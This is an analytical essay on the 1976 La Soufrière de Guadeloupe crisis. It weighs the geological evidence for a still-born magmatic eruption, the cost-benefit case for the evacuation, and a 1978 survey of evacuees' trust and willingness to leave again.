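1. A magma chamber about 6 km down had fed the sixteenth-century eruption and probably stayed active. By July 1975 its pressure had risen, either because the magma had reached a critical stage as it crystallised or because new magma had entered from below.
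2. The pressure opened steep cracks in the rock above, which caused the earthquake swarms. Hot fluids, or less probably magma, entered the cracks.
3. The cracks and the heat worked their way up to a level where the pressure was low enough for water to boil. From there, steam could carry heat upwards quickly by rising and condensing.
4. On 8 July 1976 the heat reached an underground layer of water with a way out to the air. The water flashed to steam and broke up the rock around it.
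5. Rain and groundwater refilled the layer, the heat from below boiled it again, and the explosions continued.

The strength of each explosion depended mostly on the shallow water, which explains why the explosion of 1 March 1977 was about as strong as many earlier ones even though the earthquakes had nearly stopped.

The eruption was "still-born" because the groundwater absorbed the energy. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its text. Feuillard and colleagues thought that any movement of magma out of the chamber, "if it occurred at all", could not have gone far. They also called their model qualitative, meaning they had not yet calculated how much heat or gas it needed.

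### A sealed volcano

In 1992, the geophysicist J. Zlotnicki and his colleagues proposed instead that the deep magma supplies heat at a constant rate and that the timing of eruptions depends on whether the fractures above it are open or clogged (as summarised in Boichu, Villemant and Boudon, 2011, *Degassing at La Soufrière de Guadeloupe volcano (Lesser Antilles)*).

Zlotnicki, Feuillard and Hammouya (1994), in *Water Circulations on La Soufriere Volcano Inferred by Self-Potential Surveys*, describe how the clogging happens. The volcano gets 10 to 12 metres of rain a year. In quiet periods, hot water turns more and more of the rock to clay, which seals the fractures. Heat then escapes less easily, and pressure rises in the trapped groundwater. Eventually the rock breaks and the water explodes into steam. The explosions reopen the fractures, and the cycle starts again. Feuillard co-authored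 both this paper and the still-born model, so he evidently thought sealing mattered.

The volcano's history fits this cycle only loosely. The small eruption of 1956 followed about 120 quiet years, while the much larger one of 1976 followed only 20. If pressure simply built up while the fractures were sealed, one would expect the larger eruption to follow the longer quiet period, unless the 1956 eruption had released very little of the pressure.

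### Earthquakes, magnetism and the shape of the ground

The earthquakes are the best evidence from the crisis itself that something deep was involved. A. Hirn and B. Michel showed in 1979 that during the swarms of 26 July and 16–17 August 1976, the main shocks moved from a depth of about 6 km towards the surface over a few tens of minutes to a few hours.

A rise of 6 km in an hour is about 1.7 metres a second, a brisk walking pace. Because the movement was so fast, Feuillard and colleagues thought gas had probably driven the cracks upwards. Boichu and colleagues suggest it could have been magma. Gas seems more likely, because La Soufrière's magma is viscous, and magma rising that fast would have reached the surface the same day unless something had stopped it.

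Magma rising over several months should have made the earthquakes gradually shallower. Dorel and Feuillard had suggested that this happened, but Feuillard and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the average depth stayed the same from month to month, within the margin of error. That margin was large, so they could have missed a small rise.

The sealing model explains the earthquakes less well. Feuillard and colleagues cite calculations that boiling water cannot cause earthquakes more than about 1 km down, and most of the 1975–77 earthquakes were deeper. Ordinary fault movement could account for some of them, including the strongest, on 16 August, but it does not easily explain why the earthquakes became shallower during more than one swarm.

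*The 2018 unrest phase at La Soufrière of Guadeloupe (French West Indies)* (Moretti, Komorowski and colleagues, 2020) reports 1,432 volcanic earthquakes in 2017, nearly all below magnitude 1 and mostly within 800 metres of sea level, and attributes them to hot water circulating inside the mountain. Hot water alone can therefore cause many earthquakes, but these were weaker and mostly shallower than those in 1976.

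The magnetic evidence is harder to interpret. From late August 1976, an IPGP team regularly measured the magnetic field at about 15 points around the volcano. The differences between stations changed by up to 15 nanoteslas, less than 0.05% of the Earth's field. Feuillard and colleagues thought that natural variations in the field might explain half of this. They attributed the rest to stress in the rock, which slightly changes its magnetism, and calculated that pressure changes of a few hundred bars in the chamber would be enough to cause it. They called this model tentative. As they describe it, the calculation assumes a chamber 6 km down, so it is weak evidence that the source was at that depth.

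Nobody measured any significant swelling of the ground. Feuillard and colleagues argued that their model did not require any, because a few hundred bars of extra pressure in a chamber of 1 km radius would not deform the surface measurably. We can check this with a standard formula for a pressurised sphere in elastic rock. The uplift directly above it is roughly

0.75 × P × r³ / (G × d²),

where P is the extra pressure, r the chamber's radius, d its depth and G the stiffness of the rock. With 300 bars of pressure, a depth of 6 km and typical values for stiffness (10 to 30 billion pascals), the ground rises by 2 to 6 cm. Careful levelling before and after could have detected that, but IPGP had planned its first levelling survey for 1977. Beauducel and Besson blame the lack of useful deformation data on badly installed instruments. The absence of measured swelling is therefore compatible with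 either model.

### Chlorine in the hot springs

The main evidence that magma left the chamber comes from hot springs around the volcano. The 2014 study *Chlorine isotopes of thermal springs in arc volcanoes* explains that chlorine escapes from magma at shallow depths and dissolves readily in water, so chlorine-rich springs may mean that magma is close to the surface.

The observatory has sampled the springs regularly since 1979. Chlorine in the spring nearest the summit, Carbet Échelle, rose and fell in pulses, while in springs further away it changed later and more smoothly. In *The memory of volcanic waters* (2005), Villemant, Hammouya and colleagues modelled how groundwater would carry and spread the chlorine, then worked backwards to estimate when it had entered the system. They concluded that magma had begun to intrude about 3 km down in roughly 1973 and had released gas in pulses for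 about 15 years.

Boichu and colleagues tested whether a cooling body of magma would behave like this. As magma cools, crystals form and gas comes out of the remaining liquid. The pressure rises until the surrounding rock cracks, gas escapes, and the pressure starts to build again. Once the magma is mostly crystals, it becomes much stiffer and cools more slowly, so the pulses should become less frequent. The pulses at Carbet Échelle did become less frequent, going from one every 70 to 140 days at first to one about every 400 days by 1990–91.

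The best fit was a sphere of magma with a radius of 320 metres and a volume of about 0.14 cubic kilometres, though the volume could have been anywhere from 0.01 to 0.52. The eruption of about 1530 produced roughly 0.1 cubic kilometres, so the best-fit volume would have been enough for a serious eruption.

This is a plausible explanation, but there are several problems with it:

- **The record starts too late.** Chlorine took about three months to reach Carbet Échelle, so samples from January 1979 onwards cannot show any pulse from before September 1978. Evidence of earlier pulses comes from a more distant spring, and their dates are uncertain.
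- **The date of the intrusion keeps changing.** Boichu and colleagues assumed 1 July 1976, whereas Villemant, Komorowski and colleagues (2010), in *30 years of geochemical monitoring of thermal waters and fumaroles*, proposed several intrusions between 1971 and 1976.
- **The pulses stopped too early.** The model predicted about one a year after 1992, but there were none. Boichu and colleagues suggest that clay had sealed off the spring, which had cooled from 70 °C to about air temperature. This is reasonable, but it means that the intrusion model also needs the clogging that Zlotnicki and his colleagues proposed.
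- **The ground should have swelled.** With the same elastic model as before, adding 0.14 cubic kilometres of magma 3 km down would raise the ground above it by more than 3 metres. Even 0.01 cubic kilometres would raise it by about 25 cm.

The last problem is less serious if most of the magma was in place before the first tiltmeters arrived in late August 1976. Slow uplift spread over several kilometres is hard to see, and magma would have caused less uplift if it partly filled an existing space. But even poor instruments would probably have detected a large intrusion during the autumn. If magma did intrude, either most of it was already there by the time of the evacuation or there was much less of it than the best fit suggests.

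Some chemical evidence dates from the crisis itself. Feuillard and colleagues report that fluorine and chlorine increased in springs close to the volcano in July and August 1976, while springs further away hardly changed. This suggests that magmatic gas was reaching the groundwater, but it doesn't show how far the gas had travelled.

Isotope studies have the same limitation. Hincks and colleagues cite work showing that the chlorine in the springs is clearly magmatic. They also cite a helium study, which concluded that either new magma was entering the chamber 6 km down, with a fresh batch between 1959 and 1962, or gas from deeper magma was passing through. Both models assume hot magma at that depth, so finding its gas in the springs does not show that the magma moved.

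Hincks and colleagues call the still-born eruption the more widely accepted model. That acceptance is only modest evidence, because much of the research comes from a small group. Komorowski, for example, co-wrote both that paper and the 2005 study of the springs. Villemant, Komorowski and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence for a new shallow magma intrusion at La Soufrière of Guadeloupe*, still favour an intrusion in 1976, but warn that many processes unrelated to magma can cause similar changes in hot springs.

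### A middle explanation

More recent work makes a burst of gas and heat look more plausible. In April 2018 La Soufrière had a magnitude 4.1 earthquake, its strongest since the 1976–77 crisis, but did not erupt. Moretti and colleagues, with far better instruments than anyone had in 1976, found no direct evidence that magma was rising. They concluded that deep magmatic fluids had heated and pressurised the groundwater. In *Soliciting hydrothermal systems* (2021), Robert, Moretti and colleagues reassessed the volcano's old gas measurements, including some from 1976–77, and also linked changes in the groundwater's temperature and pressure to magmatic fluids from below.

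The 2018 episode shows that strong earthquakes can occur at La Soufrière without rising magma, though it does not prove that this happened in 1976. The most likely explanation for 1976 is that the magma chamber released extra gas and heat into a partly sealed groundwater system. Some magma may also have risen to a depth of about 3 km, but the evidence is much weaker.

### What would settle it?

If the same crisis happened today, satellite positioning could probably distinguish between the models. The oldest stations on the volcano can measure movements of less than a millimetre a year. The ground within 1 km of the dome is now moving outwards by 3 to 9 mm a year, which Moretti and colleagues attribute to the shallow groundwater system. Magma rising from the chamber would deform a much wider area, which would narrow as the magma neared the surface.

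The old earthquake recordings could still help show whether magma was rising in 1976. In 2008 Beauducel and Besson were digitising them to recalculate the earthquakes' depths with a better model of the rock. If the earthquakes became steadily shallower over weeks or months, that would be good evidence for magma.

The most direct evidence might not come until the next magmatic eruption. When new magma mixes into a reservoir, the crystals already there grow rims with a different composition. Iron and magnesium then slowly spread across the boundary between crystal and rim until an eruption cools them, so a blurrier boundary means more time has passed. *Magmatic Processes at La Soufrière de Guadeloupe* (2021) used this method on four past eruptions. The method can measure periods of more than 100,000 days, and 1976 was about 18,000 days ago. If magma did intrude then, crystals from a future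 eruption might record it. The date would be rough, because the spreading almost stops when magma gets too cool.

### What became of Tazieff's reasons?

Beauducel and Besson compared the arguments for a purely phreatic eruption with what scientists learned later. They marked four of them as having failed, and attributed the first three in this table to Tazieff:

| Argument | Later evidence against it | Did it fail? |
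|---|---|---|
| No violent eruption in the historical record, and few pyroclastic-flow deposits | Geologists found repeated eruptions with such flows | Yes, as a reason for reassurance |
| Caribbean earthquake crises often end without an eruption | St Vincent erupted in 1979 and Montserrat in 1995 | Only partly; several earlier crises had ended quietly |
| The earthquakes were not migrating | Hirn and Michel found rapid upward movement | Partly; average depths did not change from month to month |
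| Steam explosions are not usually followed by magma | Mount St Helens, Pinatubo, Unzen and Montserrat | Unclear; four chosen cases cannot show what usually happens |

The historical argument has become even weaker since they made their table. *Magmatic Processes at La Soufrière de Guadeloupe* lists a small magmatic eruption in 1657, give or take 20 years. European settlement began in 1635, so magma probably reached the surface during the period when Tazieff thought there had been only steam eruptions.

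The same study casts doubt on Tazieff's argument that rising magma would need months or years to get close to the surface. The crystals suggest that the average time between the last injection of new magma into the reservoir and the eruption ranged from 19 to 361 days, depending on the eruption. The final ascent must have been shorter. There was no clear link between the length of this interval and the size of the eruption.

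Tazieff was right about the ash and the steam, which Beauducel and Besson still treat as evidence for a phreatic eruption. His forecast also came true, but this only weakly supports his reasoning, because Tomblin also estimated that a large eruption was unlikely.

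## Was the evacuation justified on what was known at the time?

Gordon Woo, who models the risk of natural disasters, warns in *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises* (2018) against dismissing the evacuation as a mistake because the feared eruption never came. A decision should be judged by the information the decision-makers had, though people tend to judge it by how it turned out.

Officials had to decide whether to evacuate, how much of the island to clear, and how long to keep people away. On the evidence they had in August, evacuating was reasonable, but the zone was larger than it needed to be. The evacuation also lasted about a month too long for the town of Basse-Terre.

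### Sixteen nodes and seven volcanologists

Hincks and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to work out what the evidence of 1976 was worth. They built a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked probabilities used to infer hidden causes from several uncertain observations. Theirs has 16 nodes:

| Type of node | What the nodes represent |
|---|---|
| Hidden (5) | Magma entering the chamber, at least 5 km down; swelling of the ground from a deep source; magma rising above the chamber; groundwater disturbed by magma at depth; groundwater disturbed by rising magma |
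| Observable (10) | Earthquakes recorded; earthquakes felt; overall earthquake activity; two kinds of tilt measurement; steam-vent activity; sulphur dioxide; fresh glass; continuous tremor; earthquakes less than 5 km deep |
| Outcome (1) | No eruption, a phreatic eruption, a magmatic eruption or a magmatic blast within three months |

Arrows run from causes to their effects, and each one needs probabilities, such as how likely scientists are to detect sulphur dioxide if magma is rising and how likely if it is not. A computer can then use these numbers to calculate how probable each hidden cause is, given the observations. The calculation uses Bayes' theorem as in the glass example, but with ten kinds of evidence at once.

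The data were too sparse to calculate the probabilities, so seven volcanologists spent two days in November 2007 estimating them. They used structured expert elicitation, a procedure for collecting probability estimates separately and combining them by a stated rule. Each expert gave a best estimate and a range for each of 62 items, and the combined figures weighted all seven experts equally. A computer then ran the network 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges.

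| Date | Probability of a magmatic eruption or blast in the next three months |
|---|---|
| July 1975 to early July 1976 | Below 0.01, even near the top of the range |
| 9 July 1976 | 0.3 (median) |
| 13 August | Slightly lower |
| 31 August | About 0.4 (mean), the peak |
| Until the end of November | Still elevated |
| December to March 1977 | Noticeably lower, but above the level before July |

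For 31 August, the network's mean probability was 0.5 for no eruption and about 0.1 for a phreatic eruption. The ranges around these figures were wide, and Hincks and colleagues concluded that nobody had grounds for calling one outcome much more likely than another.

The network's figure for 13 August, a little under 0.3, is a better guide to the decision than the 31 August figures in the paper's abstract, because by 31 August people had been away for two weeks. It is more than twice Tomblin's one in eight, but he was estimating the chance of a large eruption, while the network's figure covers any magmatic eruption, including the slow growth of a dome.

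The network also helps to show that there was a case for evacuating without the misidentified glass. The probability had already reached 0.3 the day after the first explosion, a month before anyone reported glass. Hincks and colleagues calculated how much each observation reduced the uncertainty about the outcome. Earthquakes, especially shallow ones, reduced it most, while tilt and sulphur dioxide measurements reduced it very little. The probability peaked at the end of August, when fresh glass was reported, but every other sign was also present or elevated then, so the glass can't account for the whole rise. It may still have made the advisers more certain than they should have been.

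### How far to trust the network

The network predicted the 1976 eruptions poorly. In early July, it put the probability of a phreatic eruption at no more than 0.07, near the top of the range, and the volcano exploded on the 8th. It then put the chance of another phreatic eruption at only about 0.1, because it did not account for that explosion. The volcano exploded 16 more times by 10 November. This is a reason not to take the network's figures for a magmatic eruption too literally, though it does not show that they were equally wrong.

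The experts also knew that no magmatic eruption had followed. This might have made them underestimate the chance of one, but other later knowledge could have raised their estimates. While answering, they discussed Hirn and Michel's 1979 finding that earthquakes had moved upwards during two of the swarms, which nobody knew in August 1976. Hincks and colleagues admit that the group could not fully set aside what it had learned since. They suspect that some of the probabilities are too high, particularly for a magmatic blast, and call the elicitation "rather perfunctory".

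A group of seven is close to the minimum for this method, and this one was not independent. It included at least three of the paper's four authors. One of them, Komorowski, worked at IPGP and had directed its Guadeloupe observatory. Another, Willy Aspinall, had helped monitor La Soufrière in 1976 and published a paper with Tomblin the same year. They were partly assessing the judgement of their own institute and colleagues.

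The seven experts also disagreed with one another, for example about how likely shallow earthquakes would be if deep magma was disturbing the groundwater but not rising. Four thought them very likely, and the other three gave much lower probabilities. Tazieff and his opponents had disagreed about much the same question, and the experts still could not settle it after thirty years of research.

Hincks and colleagues conclude that the decision to evacuate was rational and defensible, and that the very definite views some scientists expressed in 1976 are hard to justify. The network is better evidence against those views than for the evacuation, because it leaves out the expense and disruption of evacuating. A probability of 0.3 would justify closing a footpath but might not justify emptying a town for a year.

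### What the evacuation cost

Hincks and colleagues cite an estimate that the evacuation cost $342 million at 1976 exchange rates, or about $4,650 for each of the 73,600 evacuees. They also give the cost as 60% of Guadeloupe's "total annual per capita" GDP. This must mean 60% of the island's total annual GDP, which would put that GDP at about $570 million. The estimate leaves out uninsured belongings and farm animals, so the real cost was higher.

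Woo (2008), in *Probabilistic criteria for volcano evacuation decisions*, applied cost-benefit analysis to this kind of choice. In its simplest form, the rule is to evacuate when

p × L > C,

where p is the probability of a dangerous eruption, L is the loss that evacuating would avoid, and C is the cost of evacuating. Woo expresses the benefit as the proportion of evacuees who would owe their lives to the evacuation.

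The rule favours acting on a small risk when precautions are cheap. In his 2018 paper, Woo applied it to Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed at least 58 hikers in September 2014. He valued a day on the mountain at about $100 and a life at $10 million, and estimated that an eruption would kill 1 in 25 of that day's hikers. On these figures, officials should have closed the crater if the chance of an eruption was above 1 in 4,000 a day, or about 2.3% over three months. An evacuation that costs $4,650 a person is justified only by a much greater risk.

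For Guadeloupe, suppose that a large eruption had a probability of 0.125, as Tomblin's figures imply, and would have killed a tenth of the 73,600 people if they had stayed. The expected number of deaths avoided is

0.125 × 0.1 × 73,600 = 920,

and the cost of avoiding each one is $342 million / 920, or about $372,000.

The tenth is only an assumption. Spence, Kelman and colleagues (2005), in *Modelling expected physical impacts and human casualties from explosive volcanic eruptions*, built a casualty model and applied it to Basse-Terre and Saint-Claude. The modelled number of deaths depends on the pyroclastic flow's pressure, temperature and duration, how well buildings keep it out, and how many people have already left. At the top of the model's heat scale, everybody indoors dies, even in a well-sealed building. A flow like the one that destroyed Saint-Pierre could therefore kill far more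 than a tenth of the people in its path, but a flow confined to one valley would miss most of the evacuated zone.

The table shows the cost of each death avoided under different assumptions:

| Probability of a large eruption | 1% killed | 10% killed | 50% killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $46 million | $4.6 million | $930,000 |
| 0.125 | $3.7 million | $372,000 | $74,000 |
| 0.3 | $1.5 million | $155,000 | $31,000 |

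Whether $372,000 is a good price depends on the value officials put on saving a life. Woo's figure of $10 million for Japan comes from a 2013 source and is equivalent to about $2.5 million in 1976, since American prices roughly quadrupled between those years. At that value, the evacuation was worthwhile at Tomblin's probability if a large eruption would have killed more than about 1.5% of the population.

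A different way of valuing a life gives the opposite answer. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* (2023), a study of the volcanic field under Auckland, New Zealand, also tried valuing a life at 25 times GDP per person. Guadeloupe had roughly 325,000 inhabitants in the mid-1970s, so its GDP per person was about $1,750, which values a life at about $44,000. At that value, the evacuation cost more than eight times what it was worth, unless a large eruption was much more likely or much deadlier than in the example.

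The GDP method is a bad way to decide this case, because it gives people's lives a lower value when they live somewhere poor. The evacuees were French citizens, and it would be hard to defend evacuating a town in mainland France but not Basse-Terre at the same level of risk. Still, the calculation shows that the evacuation was a heavy burden, costing about two and a half years of average GDP for each person it moved.

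Both calculations also count the cost of the whole three and a half months against the August decision. Officials could review the evacuation as evidence came in, so they were not committing to the full cost on 15 August. If the cost was spread evenly over time, the first month cost about $98 million.

### Could officials have waited?

Opponents of the evacuation can accept Tomblin's one-in-eight estimate and still argue that officials should have waited, because people could get out quickly, as they had in July. Officials could have cleared Matouba and Saint-Claude, kept buses and boats ready for everyone else, and ordered the full evacuation only if the signs became clearer. If no magma came, most people would have kept their homes, jobs and schools. Woo accepts the general principle that where people can leave within hours, officials can delay until volcanologists are quite sure a dangerous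 eruption is coming.

The cost-loss rule can account for this by including in L only the deaths that waiting would not avoid. If a later warning had an even chance of getting everyone out in time, evacuating at once would avoid 460 expected deaths instead of 920, at about $743,000 each. If the warning had a 90% chance of working, evacuating at once would avoid 92 expected deaths, at $3.7 million each. With a life valued at $2.5 million, waiting becomes the better choice once the warning is about 85% reliable. That threshold would be somewhat higher if the calculation included the cost of keeping transport ready and of any false alarms.

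Nobody had good reason for that much confidence in mid-August. The first explosion had surprised everyone, the scientists still disagreed about what the signs meant, and there were no sirens to get people out at night.

Two other eruptions in the region show that 85% would have been optimistic. Hincks and colleagues note that scientists recorded almost no earthquakes before the Soufrière of St Vincent erupted in 1971, when the nearest seismometer was 30 km away. In 1979, instruments on the volcano itself picked up only faint tremor in the last 12 hours before the first explosion. Most of the Guadeloupe evacuees needed about that long to leave. The 1979 eruption came after the prefect's decision, however, and both cases concern the start of an eruption, not a change from steam to magma.

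Waiting was therefore a serious alternative, but officials had not prepared for it. They might have been able to wait if they had spent the three weeks after the explosion of 24 July installing sirens, assigning buses and agreeing on which signs would trigger an evacuation. By 15 August, the earthquakes were increasing and none of this was in place, so moving people out was the better choice.

### How large an area?

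The emergency zone stretched around the south of the island from Capesterre to Vieux-Habitants. An earlier hazard map, which the geologist L. Barrabé drew in 1960, dealt only with pyroclastic flows like the one that destroyed Saint-Pierre. For the prefecture, Westercamp prepared a more detailed assessment in July 1976, which considered each kind of eruption separately:

| Hazard | Westercamp's assessment in July 1976 |
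|---|---|
| Ash, mudflows, lava and avalanches from a dome | Most likely if the volcano erupted |
| Flows from a collapsing dome or lava front | Deposits would not reach Capesterre, and probably not Basse-Terre |
| Flows that fall back from a vertical explosion | Unlikely; serious damage up to about 6 km away |
| Sideways flows of the Pelée type | Risk almost nil, but could threaten nearly the whole massif |

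To estimate how far flows from a dome would travel, he plotted the distance travelled by flows at other volcanoes against how far they had descended. The points lay close to a straight line, which he could use to estimate the farthest a flow would travel in each of La Soufrière's valleys. The blast of air around a flow might be felt up to 1 or 2 km beyond its deposits.

On this assessment, Saint-Claude, about 5 km from the volcano, was clearly in danger, and the town of Basse-Terre, at 8 km, was borderline. Evacuating the whole zone made sense mainly as a precaution against a Pelée-type flow, which Westercamp thought had almost no chance of happening.

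He also recommended evacuating in stages, with officials putting the most dangerous areas on alert when an eruption was expected, evacuating the places most at risk once it began, and clearing the whole threatened area if it reached a paroxysm. The report's conclusion is slightly inconsistent with this, since it suggests only an alert for the most dangerous areas when the eruption starts. Either way, he did not recommend emptying the entire zone during modest steam explosions.

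Officials had some reason not to rely on this, since Westercamp admitted that his method was subjective and erosion had removed much of the evidence he used. His fieldwork in May and June 1977 only partly supported him. He found that most of the known deposits from vertical explosions lay within 4 km of the summit, but one was near Capesterre, so a flow from such an explosion had once travelled far down a valley. He also concluded that the sixteenth-century eruption had produced no pyroclastic flows, but later research contradicted him.

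So officials were right to include Basse-Terre. Westercamp had written only that the town was "probably" out of reach of one kind of flow, which was not enough assurance to leave people there. The case for evacuating Capesterre and Vieux-Habitants was much weaker. Westercamp had already placed Capesterre beyond the deposits of dome-collapse flows in July, and a new official map on 6 September showed both places as much less threatened. Officials reopened Vieux-Habitants and the northern part of Capesterre nine days later.

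An alert would probably have been enough for these outer areas in August. Their most likely serious danger was mudflows, which follow valleys, so officials could have moved people off the valley floors and monitored the ash building up on the slopes above. Westercamp had suggested using graduated stakes and rain gauges for this monitoring. Evacuating the outer areas entirely was excessive, but officials mostly corrected this within a month.

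Better maps could help officials compare areas, but officials still had to decide how small a risk they would accept. A revised map of February 1977 graded each area by the number of hazards that threatened it, so a place exposed to several mild hazards could rank above one exposed to a single deadly hazard. Westercamp (1980), in *Une méthode d'évaluation et de zonation des risques volcaniques à la Soufrière*, wrote that the most likely events at La Soufrière carried little risk and the catastrophic ones were unlikely, but that civil protection had to consider them all.

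### How long?

Keeping people away requires the same calculation as moving them out, except that only future costs count, because the money officials had spent in August could not be recovered. Woo (2015), in *Decision-making on Population Return At the End of an Eruption*, suggests that caution may be a sensible general principle if society can manage the consequences. But he argues for weighing the risks more explicitly when the livelihoods of evacuees such as farmers are at stake and a longer evacuation would be expensive. Both conditions applied in Guadeloupe.

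The Auckland study, *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, puts the break-even probability of volcanic impact at about 0.3% for a one-month evacuation and 0.8% for three months, with a life valued at NZ$4.46 million. A longer evacuation therefore needs a greater danger to justify it, but at La Soufrière the evidence of danger weakened as the evacuation continued.

In early September, it was still reasonable to keep the inner towns closed. The strongest earthquakes had struck only two or three weeks earlier, and scientists still believed the latest ash was mostly fresh glass. On 14 September, an explosion produced a small sideways blast that reached 1.5 km.

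Most of the reasons for concern disappeared over the next month. Scientists withdrew the reports of fresh glass, the earthquakes weakened, and by mid-October Minster thought no magma was involved. The steam vents also gave off mainly hydrogen sulphide, with little or no sulphur dioxide. The low sulphur dioxide was not strong evidence of safety, since groundwater can absorb the gas before it reaches the surface.

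The Bayesian belief network seems to support a longer evacuation, since its probability of a magmatic eruption stayed elevated until the end of November, but this may partly reflect how it classifies earthquake counts. Any month with more than 120 recorded earthquakes is "high", so August, with 5,989, and November, with 1,040, fall into the same category. The network also doesn't use earlier observations, so its estimate can't reflect weeks of weakening earthquakes, which would reassure a volcanologist.

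A rough calculation can estimate how likely a large eruption had to be to justify the last six weeks of the evacuation, from mid-October to 1 December. If the costs were spread evenly, keeping one person away for those six weeks cost about $2,000. With a life valued at $2.5 million, this was worth paying only if the person's risk of death at home was above 1 in 1,250. Suppose that a large eruption would kill a tenth of the people below the volcano, but that the new sirens and transport plans would save half of those. Keeping people away was then justified only if the probability of a large eruption during the six weeks was at least 1.6%.

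No scientist is on record with a figure for October, so the calculation can't settle the matter. Someone who still thought the chance was 5% could reasonably have kept the towns closed. But 1.6% is not obviously too low an estimate for a volcano that had been exploding for three months without producing any magma, and whose earthquakes were getting weaker.

Westercamp had given a good reason to hesitate in July, warning that a decline in activity might be only a pause and that people should not return too soon. The explosions did resume in January 1977, but the authorities did not order another evacuation. They were evidently willing to let people live with steam explosions when scientists saw no sign of magma, and by 27 October IPGP's team had reported no sign of it.

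The town of Basse-Terre could therefore have reopened fully around the end of October, with sirens and transport ready. Instead, it was open only during the day until 1 December. For Saint-Claude and Matouba, which were closer to the volcano, it was more reasonable to wait until the explosions stopped on 10 November and see whether they started again. Some of the delay probably made little difference, because many residents were in no hurry to go home.

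## What did the evacuation and the quarrel do to public trust?

If La Soufrière becomes dangerous again, officials will need people to believe the scientists and leave when told to. In 1978, one to two years after the return, de Vanssay asked former evacuees whether they would. About three-quarters said they would trust scientists to tell them about the volcano, and a similar share would leave if ordered. But many said they would go only if forced, and they had reasons for this besides the false alarm and the scientists' quarrel.

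### A survey carried home by schoolchildren

De Vanssay distributed 600 copies of a seven-page questionnaire through schools in Basse-Terre and Saint-Claude. Children took them home for their parents to fill in, and primary-school pupils who brought back a completed copy got sweets. She received 392 usable replies: 186 from Saint-Claude and Matouba, 133 from the town of Basse-Terre and neighbouring Baillif, 57 from communes further out, and 16 without an address.

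The 65% return rate is good for a long questionnaire, and some of the missing copies never reached a family. At one girls' school in the centre of Basse-Terre, the headmaster barely listened to her explanation, and teachers filled in the few copies that came back.

She acknowledged that the sample was not representative. It left out most people without school-age children, including the elderly. It also missed families who had moved away for good, who may have been the most frightened or the most disillusioned. She counted the answers by hand and could make few cross-comparisons, so we can't tell whether the people who thought the danger was exaggerated were also the ones who would refuse to leave.

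Some people were suspicious of the survey itself. A trial version included a question about whether respondents had joined a union or a political party since 1976. An election was approaching, and some head teachers seemed to think the real purpose was to list activists. The researcher removed the references to unions and parties, leaving only associations, religious groups and other organisations.

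The survey's biggest limitation is that nobody had asked the same questions before the crisis, so it can show how much people trusted scientists in 1978 but not how much that trust had changed.

### Would they leave again?

Respondents could tick more than one answer, and many did, so the percentages in this table overlap:

| Answer in 1978 | Saint-Claude | Basse-Terre | Outer communes |
|---|---|---|---|
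| The danger in August 1976 was exaggerated | 23% | 20% | 16% |
| There was no danger | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Would leave if ordered | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| Would leave only if forced | 40% | 35% | 21% |

In all three areas, 43 to 45% said the danger had been real and 48% said it had been unpredictable. De Vanssay called these answers mistaken because, given what scientists had since learned about the volcano's steam eruptions, nobody had been in serious danger. But that judges people by the outcome, and both answers were reasonable on the evidence available in August 1976.

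The people who lived closest to the volcano were the most likely to say there had been no danger and to resist leaving. They had also seen the most explosions at close range without coming to harm.

The 40% figure probably overstates how many people in Saint-Claude would stay. The most common combination of answers was "if ordered" and "only if forced", and some people may have seen little difference between the two because police enforced the order in 1976. Refusing to leave is also easier on a questionnaire than under a column of ash. One teacher in Saint-Claude insisted that she would leave only to take the children to safety and then come straight back, yet she had packed an emergency bag when she first returned home.

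Even so, the figure is far higher than the number who refused to leave in 1976, about 2,000 people or less than 3% of the zone's population. If even a quarter of those who chose "only if forced" actually refused to leave, the police would have far more people to persuade than in 1976.

### What did false alarms do to compliance?

People around La Soufrière had fled before, and no disaster had followed. During the small eruption of 1956, about 18,000 reportedly left the area on their own initiative, apparently for no more than a few days. In July 1976 about 25,000 fled, and the authorities soon asked them to come home. When the order to evacuate came five weeks later, nearly everyone obeyed.

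So an earlier false alarm did not stop people leaving in August. It may still have had an effect, because the earthquakes were much worse by then and officials provided buses and boats. People had also fled in July by their own choice, so no official warning had turned out to be wrong.

The August evacuation was a different kind of false alarm, since it was official and lasted three and a half months. Afterwards people reacted less to ash. When some fell on Baillif after its residents had returned in October, they left at once but were home that afternoon. Ash fell heavily on Saint-Claude in January 1977, and almost nobody fled. By 1978 only 12 to 16% of respondents in Saint-Claude and Basse-Terre said an ashfall would be enough to make them leave.

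De Vanssay regarded this partly as learning, and she was right about steam explosions like those of 1976. Most of the ash did not endanger people several kilometres away, and fleeing every explosion would have made normal life impossible. But a magmatic eruption might begin with the same kind of ash, and someone who has learned to stay indoors until the ash stops falling could lose the hours needed to escape.

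She found a warning in American research on disasters. At Pass Christian, Mississippi, some residents who had survived earlier storms chose to stay home during Hurricane Camille and died. This differs somewhat from ignoring a warning after false alarms, because the earlier storms were real, but in both cases people judge the next danger by what happened to them last time.

Precautions also lapsed quickly. Of the 227 car owners in the sample, 95 said they had parked for a quick getaway in 1977, but only 53 still did so in 1978. Many left these questions blank, so the true numbers may be higher. In Saint-Claude, 21% still kept a bag packed.

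La Soufrière has not erupted since 1977, so nobody knows how people would respond to another evacuation order. The survey gives good reason to expect more resistance than in 1976, but not to conclude that the false alarm was the main cause.

### The cost of having left

A third of those who answered the question said thieves had taken their property during the evacuation, often chickens, pigeons or piglets. De Vanssay thought some of the animals had probably strayed or been killed by hungry dogs, since the gendarmerie had recorded far fewer thefts. Whatever the cause, families who came home to find animals missing had a reason to stay next time.

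Money was another worry. In Basse-Terre, a poor family could live partly on its own animals, breadfruit and yams, but in Grande-Terre it had to pay for everything. In the survey, 79% thought it important to have cash for another evacuation, but only 19% were saving for one, and several wrote that they could not afford to. Civil servants had kept their full salaries throughout, so the evacuation cost some families much more than others.

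Respondents also remembered how people in Grande-Terre had treated them. Only 15% had been directly involved in an incident between evacuees and locals, but 85% had heard of one, and 79% thought these memories would matter in another evacuation. Nearly half of those who answered did not know where they would go. Of those who did, only half planned to go to Grande-Terre.

In June 1979, floods in Le Moule, a town in Grande-Terre, raised the possibility of an evacuation. Some people in Basse-Terre were saying that it would serve the residents right, as long as they did not come to Basse-Terre.

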